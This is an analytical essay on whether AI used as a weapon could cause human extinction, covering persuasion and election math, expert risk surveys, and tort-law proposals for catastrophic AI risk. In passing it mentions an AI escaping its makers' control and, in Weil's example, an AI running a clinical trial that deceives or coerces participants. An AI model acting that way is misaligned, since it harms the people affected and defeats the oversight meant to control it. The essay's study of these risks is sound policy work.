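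A simple calculation shows why. Suppose one candidate leads another by 51% to 49% among ten million voters. To overturn the result, a campaign must persuade just over 100,000 of the leader's supporters to switch. If one in ten switches after talking to an AI, the campaign needs about a million conversations. If the effect fades until only one in 50 still switches on polling day, it needs about five million, which is nearly everyone who supports the leader. Software could easily hold that many conversations, but most people would have no reason to take part. The other side could use AI as well. (Points on an opinion scale aren't votes, so the experiments don't reveal the real switching rate.)

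In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated online campaign for the leading candidate. Nobody established how many votes the campaign had changed. The country held a new election the following May, and its institutions survived. The case suggests that suspected manipulation can disrupt a democracy even without proof that it worked, but that a functioning state can recover.

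Coordinated disinformation, in which one organisation runs many fake accounts to spread falsehoods, used to require many workers. AI removes much of that labour and lets each account hold a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI this way. Websites can verify users to make fake accounts harder to create, but research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

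Average effects may also hide effects on the people who matter most for public order. In a country of ten million, 1,000 violent people are one in 10,000, too few to noticeably change an average. An AI that persuaded nobody else could still cause serious unrest if it found those people and helped them organise. The experiments provide no evidence that an AI could do this, since they concerned ordinary policies and charitable giving. Hackenburg and colleagues do not establish how effects in single conversations would add up across a society.

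### During a war or an epidemic

A cyberattack alone could plausibly disrupt essential services for days or weeks, and AI persuasion could tip a very close election. A stable country would probably survive either. The danger is greater in a country already at war or facing an epidemic, because the things that normally limit the damage may fail.

In a war, the attacker may want the electricity to stay off, and repairs take longer if engineers are under fire and replacement parts can't get through. In the earlier example, increasing the repair time from three days to 30 put 60 power stations out of action without any extra attacks. An epidemic could also slow repairs by keeping engineers at home sick. Even a short outage could be decisive if it delayed an army's response to an invasion, and between nuclear powers it could add to the risk of escalation.

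Persuasion also needs less time to do harm in an emergency. People decide within hours whether to evacuate and within weeks whether to accept a vaccine, before most of the effect of a conversation may have faded. A small change in behaviour can then have a large effect. Suppose each person with a disease would infect four others if nobody were immune. With a fully effective vaccine and people mixing evenly, the number each case infects is:

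$$R = 4 \times (1 - v)$$

Here $v$ is the share of people vaccinated. At 78%, each case infects 0.88 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. If disinformation reduces the share to 73%, each case infects 1.08 others, and the outbreak grows. A drop of five percentage points would hardly matter if vaccination were far above or below the threshold of 75%. Health services could also use persuasive AI to raise the share, if people trusted them enough to talk.

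Cyberattacks and persuasion can be difficult to combine, because a blackout that shuts down phone networks also cuts people off from the attacker's chatbots and fake accounts. Disinformation would work better before the blackout or in places that still had power. In those places, false reports about the cause of the blackout could start a panic or provoke retaliation against the wrong country.

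## How likely experts think it is

AI researchers typically give about a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad, while people with a record of accurate forecasting give much lower figures. Neither figure is for weaponised AI alone. Most surveys cover AI in general, so a respondent may be thinking of a terrorist using AI to make a virus, an AI system escaping its makers' control, or both. The few questions about deliberate misuse concern much smaller disasters.

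### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents and reused almost all the earlier questions, so its results are fairly easy to compare with those of earlier surveys.

The fourth round of the AI Impacts survey appeared in September 2026, although researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about one in ten replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The main question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".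 The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

A respondent could answer 10% while thinking that nine-tenths of that risk was permanent disempowerment rather than extinction. The main question also doesn't cover what would cause the disaster.

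A separate question about the next thirty years dealt more directly with misuse. Roughly 70% of respondents thought dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These answers don't measure how likely respondents thought extinction was, because a person can be extremely concerned about an attack that kills thousands and still think extinction very unlikely. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% of the 103 researchers in a Cybernews poll named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, but this result also doesn't measure how likely any of the dangers is.

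The wording of a question can change the answers considerably. In the 2023 round, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how AI Impacts asked. In the latest round, the date by which respondents expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. For every occupation being automatable, it was 2098, though the two events should be nearly the same. Many researchers evidently have no settled estimate and work one out when asked.

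Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the way AI Impacts frames its questions inflates the danger. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The sample may also understate the danger, because frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names, so their staff are probably under-represented.

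*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. The researchers warn that the models are probably repeating published polls, so their agreement with the 10% figure is not independent support for it.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists from June to October 2022 to estimate long-term dangers and try to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with a track record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events a year or so away.

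The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. The median AI specialist gave 12% and 3%.

The superforecasters' answers about engineered pathogens are more relevant to weapons. They put the chance of such a pathogen causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8%, and of one causing extinction at about 0.01%. Dividing these medians suggests that about one in 80 engineered-pathogen catastrophes would cause extinction, compared with about one in six AI catastrophes. These ratios are only a rough guide, since no single forecaster need hold both median views. The estimates are close to the view that such weapons could devastate humanity but would be very unlikely to exterminate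 it. However, the question also covered pathogens engineered without AI and accidental releases.

These forecasts predate ChatGPT. The first results on the accuracy of the participants' near-term forecasts, published in September 2025, showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would by then have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Overall the two groups were about equally accurate. That removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' long-term figures, but it doesn't show that the specialists' figures are right, because predicting how fast a technology improves is different from predicting whether it will kill people.

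### Panels that ask about particular disasters

In 2025 the institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, but at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell back to about 0.4%. Over ten years, 0.3% a year adds up to about 3%, and 1.5% to about 14%.

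Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in 2025, so their estimate became relevant early. That estimate is still based on a test score, and the later laboratory trial with novices found much smaller gains in practical work than on written tests. The question also covers laboratory accidents, not only attacks, and 100,000 deaths is about one person in 80,000 worldwide.

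The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026 about AI directly causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, adds the medians for the question without any assumption about the speed of progress:

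| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Slow progress means AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The same people answered the same question under both assumptions, so differences in definition or recruitment can't explain the gap between the last two rows.

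Forecasters mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and runaway AI as ways this could happen, but the published medians aren't broken down by cause. The institute did ask what might cause a far smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050, and superforecasters 70%. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. This ranking probably understates weaponisation in the broad sense, since many cyberattacks and military systems are weapons.

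*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of deliberate misuse. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

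One of the 24 risks, "weapons & cyberattacks", covers people deliberately using AI to develop weapons or cause mass harm. On average, the experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as usual, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

These numbers are far higher than the standing panel's mainly because "catastrophe" here covers much milder events. An event would qualify if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy, so a huge cyberattack could count without killing anyone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless described a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions". By comparison, killing 10% of humanity would mean about 820 million deaths.

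The 21% is also a mean, which a few very worried people can pull up. If nine experts answer 1% and one answers 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. The study's 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% describes uncertainty about the average, and individual experts disagreed far more widely. The estimate cannot be added to the 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", because an AI-designed bioweapon could fall under either heading.

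### Official assessments

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest official assessment. Bengio and colleagues wrote it with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It reviews existing research and did not survey experts, so it gives no median estimate. Unlike most opinion surveys, it treats malicious use separately from malfunctions such as loss of control.

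The review draws on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Where it relies on the institute's panels, it can't independently confirm their forecasts. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

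Official bodies tend to be more definite about narrower events. The NCSC thinks a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 is "highly likely", which means 80% to 90% on the scale used by British intelligence. That forecast is about deliberate misuse, but of a kind that would be a serious crime and fall far short of ending civilisation.

None of these estimates gives the probability that people using AI as a weapon will cause human extinction. Deriving one from the 10% in AI Impacts' survey would mean inventing the share due to weaponised AI. The figures for misuse can't be scaled up either, because they don't show how often an attack that kills a million people would go on to kill everyone.

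### Why informed people disagree

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an attempt to help 22 people who disagreed about the danger find out why. The concerned participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Both groups answered the same question, so definitions alone can't explain the more than 160-fold gap.

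Estimates differ partly because people start from different comparisons. A forecaster who begins with the record of past technologies finds none that has caused human extinction, and so starts close to zero. Someone who thinks of superintelligence as a more capable competitor may start with the many species that people have wiped out. Neither comparison fits AI well, and for weapons the record is only slightly more helpful. There have been terrorist attacks and pandemics, but there are no examples of severe disruption leading to a permanent outcome, which is the step Sienicki and Sienicki consider most uncertain.

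Who chooses to reply can also skew a survey's results. Suppose 34% of all AI researchers would give at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and these people are twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey. They would then make up 51% of the replies. Nobody knows whether this happened in AI Impacts' survey, but with a response rate of 10%, it easily could have. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public form on which people could nominate themselves, and they acknowledge that such volunteers may be unusually worried.

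Sampling bias is a bigger problem with interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with twelve current and former AI laboratory employees, says that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at roughly half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. Palisade Research, which published the interviews, acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. The interviews are good evidence of what some insiders believe, but they don't show how common those beliefs are.

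Weather forecasters who are too pessimistic find out within days, but experience can hardly separate good forecasters of extinction from bad ones. Nobody would be left to compare their forecasts after an extinction, and survival is only weak evidence. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The first gives humanity a 90% chance of reaching 2100 and the second gives it 99%, so a century of survival would favour the second forecaster by only 1.1 to 1.

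### Whether to state a number at all

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Soon afterwards, Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific", according to Prothom Alo. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that nobody has grounds for such numbers. The estimates are also mostly not about misuse. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains that researchers who focus on these scenarios mainly fear an unintended loss of control.

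Geoffrey Hinton thinks a 10% chance within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also says "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

The argument for using numbers is that verbal estimates can hide just as much ignorance. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Stating the odds as numbers would have exposed this disagreement.

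Governments that refuse to estimate the risk still make decisions that depend on its size. A minister who decides that a safeguard isn't worth the money is acting as though the risk is below some level, even if nobody has written that level down.

Abbass is right that nobody has measured these probabilities. A headline figure of 10% looks far more reliable than it is, which is a reason to publish the range and the exact question with it. The estimates are more useful for comparisons, such as how much the same panel's answer changes when AI progresses faster, than as measures of the risk.

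### A small chance of an enormous loss

People often use these probabilities to calculate an expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do:

$$\text{Expected loss} = \text{probability} \times \text{loss}$$

The median superforecaster on the institute's panel gave a 0.1% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of at least 820,000 lives. A $10 billion programme that cut the risk by a tenth, to 0.09%, would save 82,000 lives on average, at about $122,000 each. If the risk is 0.3%, as the experts estimated, the same proportional cut would cost about $41,000 per life. American regulators routinely value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the programme looks well worth its cost even on the superforecasters' lower estimate.

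If the programme worked only against deliberate misuse, and misuse made up a quarter of the risk, each life saved would cost about $490,000, which would still be cheap. But the tenth and the quarter are both invented figures, and the programme might save nobody.

The calculation becomes stranger when it includes people not yet born. Suppose somebody claims that the programme also reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and that extinction would prevent ten million billion future lives. That gives ten million lives saved, about 120 times the 82,000 from the original calculation. A probability that nobody could check now outweighs everything else, so a rival project could win the money by claiming a reduction of two in a billion.

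Philosophers call a willingness to accept whatever such sums imply "fanaticism". Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that a person may reasonably ignore a probability if it is small enough. One difficulty is choosing the threshold. A risk of one in 1,000 over four years is less than one in a million on any given day, so someone who ignored every one-in-a-million risk could end up ignoring the whole risk by considering each day separately. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson argues that the alternatives to fanaticism have consequences at least as hard to accept, such as letting a tiny change in probability decide whether an enormous benefit matters at all.

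Governments often don't need to settle this argument. In the example, the programme is worth $10 billion for the benefit to people alive today alone, provided that it does reduce the risk by about a tenth.

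## Why a legal analysis might set extinction aside

Forecasters can't say how likely weaponised AI is to cause extinction, and a lawyer who writes about AI may not need to know. Someone explaining how the victims of a faulty car can sue, for example, has no reason to discuss extinction. Lawyers may also leave it out for several other reasons, some much better than others.

### Leaving extinction out and denying it

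A legal analysis can leave out extinction without denying that it could happen. To leave it out, the analysis needs only a reason why the subject belongs elsewhere, whereas denying it would be a claim about the world, which requires evidence and which new evidence could overturn.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the American law professor Ryan Calo (2017) lists five groups of questions for policymakers: justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and lost jobs. Extinction isn't among them, and he explains why in a separate section called "On the AI Apocalypse". He argues that AI poses no existential threat "in anything like the foreseeable future", though he adds that even a remote chance would deserve some attention.

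Calo considers three ways AI might end humanity. He dismisses as science fiction the idea that an AI would decide to kill everyone. He also doubts that an AI could destroy the world while pursuing a badly chosen goal, because such an AI would have to outwit all of humanity while being too primitive to care about anything but paperclips. He finds it "more worrying" that a person or group might use AI to threaten society, for example by compromising nuclear security, destabilising markets or inciting violence with targeted misinformation. But he calls the path from such an attack to an existential threat "narrow", and for now the stuff of graphic novels.

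Calo's conclusion about weaponised AI is close to that of RAND's researchers, who thought extinction would be very hard to achieve. They reached theirs by working through warheads, pathogens and gases, whereas Calo discusses the question in one paragraph.

He returned to the subject after the 2023 extinction statement, in an essay that The Wire Science republished. He argues that prioritising a "speculative, dystopic risk of annihilation" distracts from harms such as bias, surveillance and lost jobs. He discusses two routes to extinction: an AI that becomes conscious and hostile, and a series of rare shocks after people have given AI control of infrastructure, defence and markets. He doesn't mention a person using AI as a weapon, the scenario that had worried him more in 2017, so the essay is weak evidence against that scenario.

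Calo's reasons for distrusting the warnings also changed. In 2017 he reported the view that the warnings came almost entirely from people who had never worked in AI. By 2023 hundreds of signatories identified themselves as AI scientists, and he asked why the people who build and profit from AI were raising the alarm.

Some of his 2017 evidence is out of date. He quoted a computer scientist who thought robots were about as smart as insects, but AI models have since broken into well-secured test networks on their own. His claim about the narrow path holds up better because it also depends on how hard it is to kill everyone.

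Other legal scholars start with a different problem. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, starts with a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, worry that AI could make the law incoherent because courts treat it as an object even when it seems to act like a person. Neither choice of subject is evidence about whether extinction is possible.

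### Who would sue whom

Liability law mostly decides who pays after someone has been hurt, and someone has to be alive to bring the case. Much of it is tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless driving, but not breach of contract. A claimant normally has to identify who was responsible and show that their conduct caused the harm. In a negligence case, the claimant must also show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm.

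Kingston's car accident fits this pattern well because it involves one victim, one vehicle and a short list of companies to sue. Weaponised AI fits less well, though not every element is a serious obstacle.

If a group used a chatbot to help make a virus, the attackers would obviously be responsible, which makes this case easier than one in which an AI system does something nobody intended. But the attackers may be dead or penniless, so the victims would probably sue the companies behind the chatbot. One company may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third sold access to it. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, says the victims could potentially sue all three and, in most American states, collect the full award from any one of them. Recovering damages is harder if the companies are in different countries. *Unbounded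 Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that the responsibility of a foreign company that supplied the original model remains unsettled.

Causation is a bigger problem, because the attackers might have succeeded without AI. If AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by $k$, the share of successful attacks that would otherwise have failed is:

$$\text{Share due to AI} = \frac{k-1}{k}$$

A civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not, so on statistics alone $k$ would have to be greater than 2. In the laboratory trial with novices, mid-2025 models multiplied success at a typical task by an estimated 1.42, which gives a share of about 30%. At the top of the trial's interval, 2.62, the share would be 62%. Evidence about the particular attackers could matter more than either figure, for example if their chat records showed that the model corrected a mistake they had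 been making for months.

Foreseeability should be easier to prove, because a company that tests whether its models can help with biological weapons can hardly claim it didn't foresee that risk.

Extinction differs in kind from other harms only because it leaves no one to bring a claim, and even this difference is smaller than it looks. Weil calls a harm "practically non-compensable" if nobody could sue or collect compensation. Examples include extinction, a disaster that stops the courts from working, and one that costs more than the company and its insurers can pay.

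He says current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. At the regulators' figure of about $10 million a life, such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. (Courts tend to award somewhat less per death.) A company worth $1 trillion could pay for more, if it could sell everything it owned at full value:

| Deaths | Damages at $10 million each | Share a $1 trillion company could pay |
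|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | All |
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | All, leaving the company with nothing |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 10% |
| 8 billion | $80,000 trillion | None, because nobody is left to sue |

A lawyer who leaves out extinction because nobody could collect damages would have almost as good a reason to leave out an epidemic that kills a million people, yet few would want to omit such an epidemic from a discussion of dangerous technology.

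### The gap between the risk and the bill

The limit on what a company can pay affects its behaviour long before any disaster. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 8\text{ billion} \times \$10\text{ million} = \$80\text{ billion}$$

A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected liability for a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance is at most $1 million. Even this figure is too high for extinction, because no court would be left to order payment.

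If a six-month delay would cost the company $100 million and halve the risk, it would reduce the expected loss to humanity by $40 billion but the company's expected bill by at most $500,000. An executive who considered only the company's finances would release the model now. Executives would also die in the disaster, which gives them a reason to be careful, but Weil points out that they don't care as much about their own deaths as the world should care about eight billion deaths.

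The gap remains even if the risk is very low. At a probability of one in a billion, the expected loss would be $80 million and the company's maximum expected bill would be $1,000. The ratio is still 80,000 to one, because the same probability multiplies both figures.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate, so liability law has to change if it is to make developers careful. Someone who sets extinction aside because courts can't deal with it draws the opposite conclusion.

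### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts charge companies for catastrophic risk when their AI systems cause smaller harms. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's own loss. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces people into taking a risky drug, and a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

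That example involves misalignment, but the same method could apply to misuse. Suppose a gang uses a model to make a pathogen that infects 50 people and then dies out. If a jury decided that releasing the model without better safeguards had carried a one in 10,000 risk of killing a million people, the expected loss would be $1 billion, or $20 million for each victim.

American law would have to change considerably. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to make them many times larger than the compensation, whereas in Weil's example they are 200 times larger. He also wants strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts already apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

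State courts could make these changes, but Weil prefers legislation because companies need to know the rules before they decide whether to release a model. He would also require companies to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a cautious insurer has to approve the risk. According to Harvard College (2026), he was still presenting strict liability, insurance and punitive damages as a package in February 2026.

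The proposal depends on having near misses to charge for, and Weil concedes that it works badly if they are unlikely. To make a company bear the whole risk on average, the award has to rise as near misses become rarer:

$$\text{Award} = \frac{\text{expected loss from the catastrophe}}{\text{chance of a near-miss lawsuit}}$$

If there is only a 10% chance that a risky system will lead to such a lawsuit, the $2 billion in Weil's example becomes $20 billion. For the $80 billion extinction risk, the award would have to be $800 billion. If the chance is 5%, it would have to be $1.6 trillion, which is more than the company is worth, so that award would be uncollectable too. The proposal can therefore narrow the gap but can't always close it.

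Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, a developer could stop its chatbot from helping with crude poisons but leave it able to help an expert design a virus. Weil accepts that this could happen in his forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and he wants the largest punitive damages to fall on accidents whose prevention would also do most to prevent a catastrophe. That is sensible, but a jury would have to judge how much preventing a particular accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

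Juries would have to estimate the risk as well. In the forecasting study that brought concerned participants and sceptics together, the two groups' estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. If the experts in Weil's clinical trial case disagreed that much, the same lawsuit could produce punitive damages of $2 billion or $12.5 million. Weil replies that the jury would be judging one system, after seeing how it failed, and that random errors matter little if juries get the risk about right on average. The point about averages is more reassuring for a company that expects hundreds of lawsuits than for one that expects a single enormous one.

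Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. By his account, they suggest the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It limited what American nuclear power companies would have to pay after an accident and required them to insure themselves up to that limit, so the public in effect bears any losses above it. Weil thinks this makes sense if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to make companies careful, because it relieves them of responsibility for the worst accidents. Tran likewise asks why taxpayers should underwrite the risks of a private technology.

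Perhaps the most serious limitation of liability for weaponised AI is that many of the most capable attackers are governments. Weil acknowledges that private companies may be unable to stop a state from stealing their models, and that liability would start to break down if governments took over AI development. A lawsuit might lead a developer to improve its security but would do little to deter a military bioweapons programme.

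### Scenarios as evidence

Judges decide disputes between particular people using evidence. Nobody could prove in court that a future pathogen will kill everyone, and a scholar who studies court decisions has no rulings about extinction to analyse. Other uses of AI provide much more material. Calo cites *Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about a computer-generated score used in sentencing. The court held that a defendant couldn't challenge the algorithm but could review and dispute the score. A lawyer can examine the court's reasoning and say whether it was fair.

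This is a good reason to leave extinction out of a study of court cases, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a proposal for new laws. Legislators don't need proof that a disaster will happen, only good evidence of a risk. Police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone, and regulators set aircraft safety standards before the aircraft carry passengers. Calo himself discusses how safe driverless cars should be before governments allow or encourage them.

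Weil adds that anyone who wants to reduce the risks of AI, whether through liability, regulation or charity, has to estimate them. Regulators have to make that estimate before a model is released, when they know less about it than a jury would after an accident.

Authors may also prefer to write about problems that governments can address now. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* prioritises the regulation of military AI over the distant effects of superintelligence, because arms manufacturers are already investing in AI and partnering with AI companies.

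A lawyer also doesn't need past cases to write about a danger. Lawyers have good reason to write about nuclear weapons, even though no two countries have fought a nuclear war against each other.

### Weapons and the laws that exempt them

A lawyer who specialises in liability or consumer protection might leave weapons to colleagues in international humanitarian law. That is reasonable for an autonomous drone on a battlefield, but less reasonable for a cult that uses AI to make a virus in peacetime, since humanitarian law applies to armed conflict. Criminal law covers the cult's attack, but it doesn't necessarily specify which safeguards the AI developer should build.

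Humanitarian law may not be adequate for the drone either. In *Taming the Terminator*, Chang analyses its shortcomings for autonomous weapons. He recommends more limited measures because he thinks geopolitics makes comprehensive international rules difficult. One difficulty with autonomous weapons is finding someone to hold responsible. Calo reports anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's concern that armies may keep a soldier "in the loop" only to take the blame for what the machine does.

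Civilian AI laws also contain explicit exemptions for military use. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defence, and it allows countries to exempt activities that protect their national security. A lawyer explaining either text therefore has a good reason not to discuss how armies use AI.

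But the exemptions depend on what the AI is for, not on how many people it could kill. A company that sells a chatbot to the public is still subject to the AI Act if a terrorist misuses the chatbot. The exemptions are therefore a reason to leave out armies and intelligence agencies, but not extinction caused by a private attacker with a commercial model.

They also assume that civilian and military AI are easier to separate than they often are. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that AI weapons use models developed for civilians. A company might train a model under civilian rules and then supply it to an army for uses those rules don't cover. Shaw, Herzog and Potter, in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, add that a laboratory's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the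 risk from weapons of mass destruction. A commercial decision may therefore matter to arms control even if no government is involved.

### What falls into the gap

If experts on civilian AI leave weapons to experts on arms control, both groups may miss some important questions. In *The CELL approach*, Titus and Conn describe a working group on autonomous weapons that tried to prevent this. Its military and legal members explained that a commander must be able to foresee whether an attack's effects would be lawful. The designers therefore need to know where and how people will use the system, long before anyone takes it to war. The engineers could then say which design requirements were feasible.

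Such conversations can be hard to start. Titus, a philosopher, had seen legal and policy experts struggle to apply their knowledge to the latest systems, and was surprised that young engineers were afraid to discuss autonomous weapons in public. Her working group met privately over a long period, partly so that members could admit what they didn't know.

Lawyers who set extinction aside can also overlook smaller attacks if they treat "weaponised AI" as a synonym for extinction. At $10 million a life, an AI-assisted poisoning that killed 20 people would cause $200 million of harm, which existing insurance could easily cover. Courts could identify the victims, hear evidence about the model and order someone to pay. Under Weil's proposal, a court could also make a company in such a case pay for the risk of something far worse. Calo avoids overlooking smaller attacks by keeping the use of force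 on his list while leaving extinction off it.

However, liability law doesn't cover every smaller attack. Weil counts political disinformation and election interference among the harms that the law doesn't compensate, even when the defendant could pay.

Leaving out the worst case may also weaken the motive for making rules. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* argues that nuclear arms control gained support only as societies recognised the scale of the threat. But fear can also produce bad rules. Weil thinks American safety regulation almost entirely stifled nuclear energy, even though nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas. And Druzin and his co-authors argue that a government may have a legal duty to act whether or not its citizens are frightened.

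Technical researchers have also limited their scope. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examine 29 research directions that might help prevent AI from causing human extinction. They leave out smaller global catastrophes, partly because people agree more easily on what counts as extinction. They also leave out other safety and ethical problems, but say this is not a judgement of their importance.

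They also leave out "hazardous deliverables", meaning dangerous technologies that people might develop with AI's help, such as new nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They still count this danger among several "extremely costly potentialities". They do cover cases where the AI itself is the weapon, such as a military or terrorist group building a dangerously powerful AI in the hope of using it to threaten its enemies.

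The omission makes sense for a technical agenda. Much of the research the agenda discusses would help people understand, instruct and control AI systems, and an AI that follows instructions more reliably could be more useful to someone who wants to make a virus. The scenarios Critch later wrote with Tsimerman include a company that releases pathogens.

Critch and Krueger suggest that "safe and ethical oversight" could deal with AI-built weapons, and much of that oversight would fall to lawyers and regulators. If the lawyers have left extinction to the technical researchers, neither group covers an AI-designed pathogen that could kill everyone.

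## The case that the law must address extinction risk

A lawyer can decide that extinction is somebody else's subject. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, think governments can't. They argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, so a government that waits for proof is breaking the law. Their argument goes like this:

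1. AI might cause human extinction, though scientists disagree about whether the threat is real.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so this disagreement doesn't excuse a failure to act.
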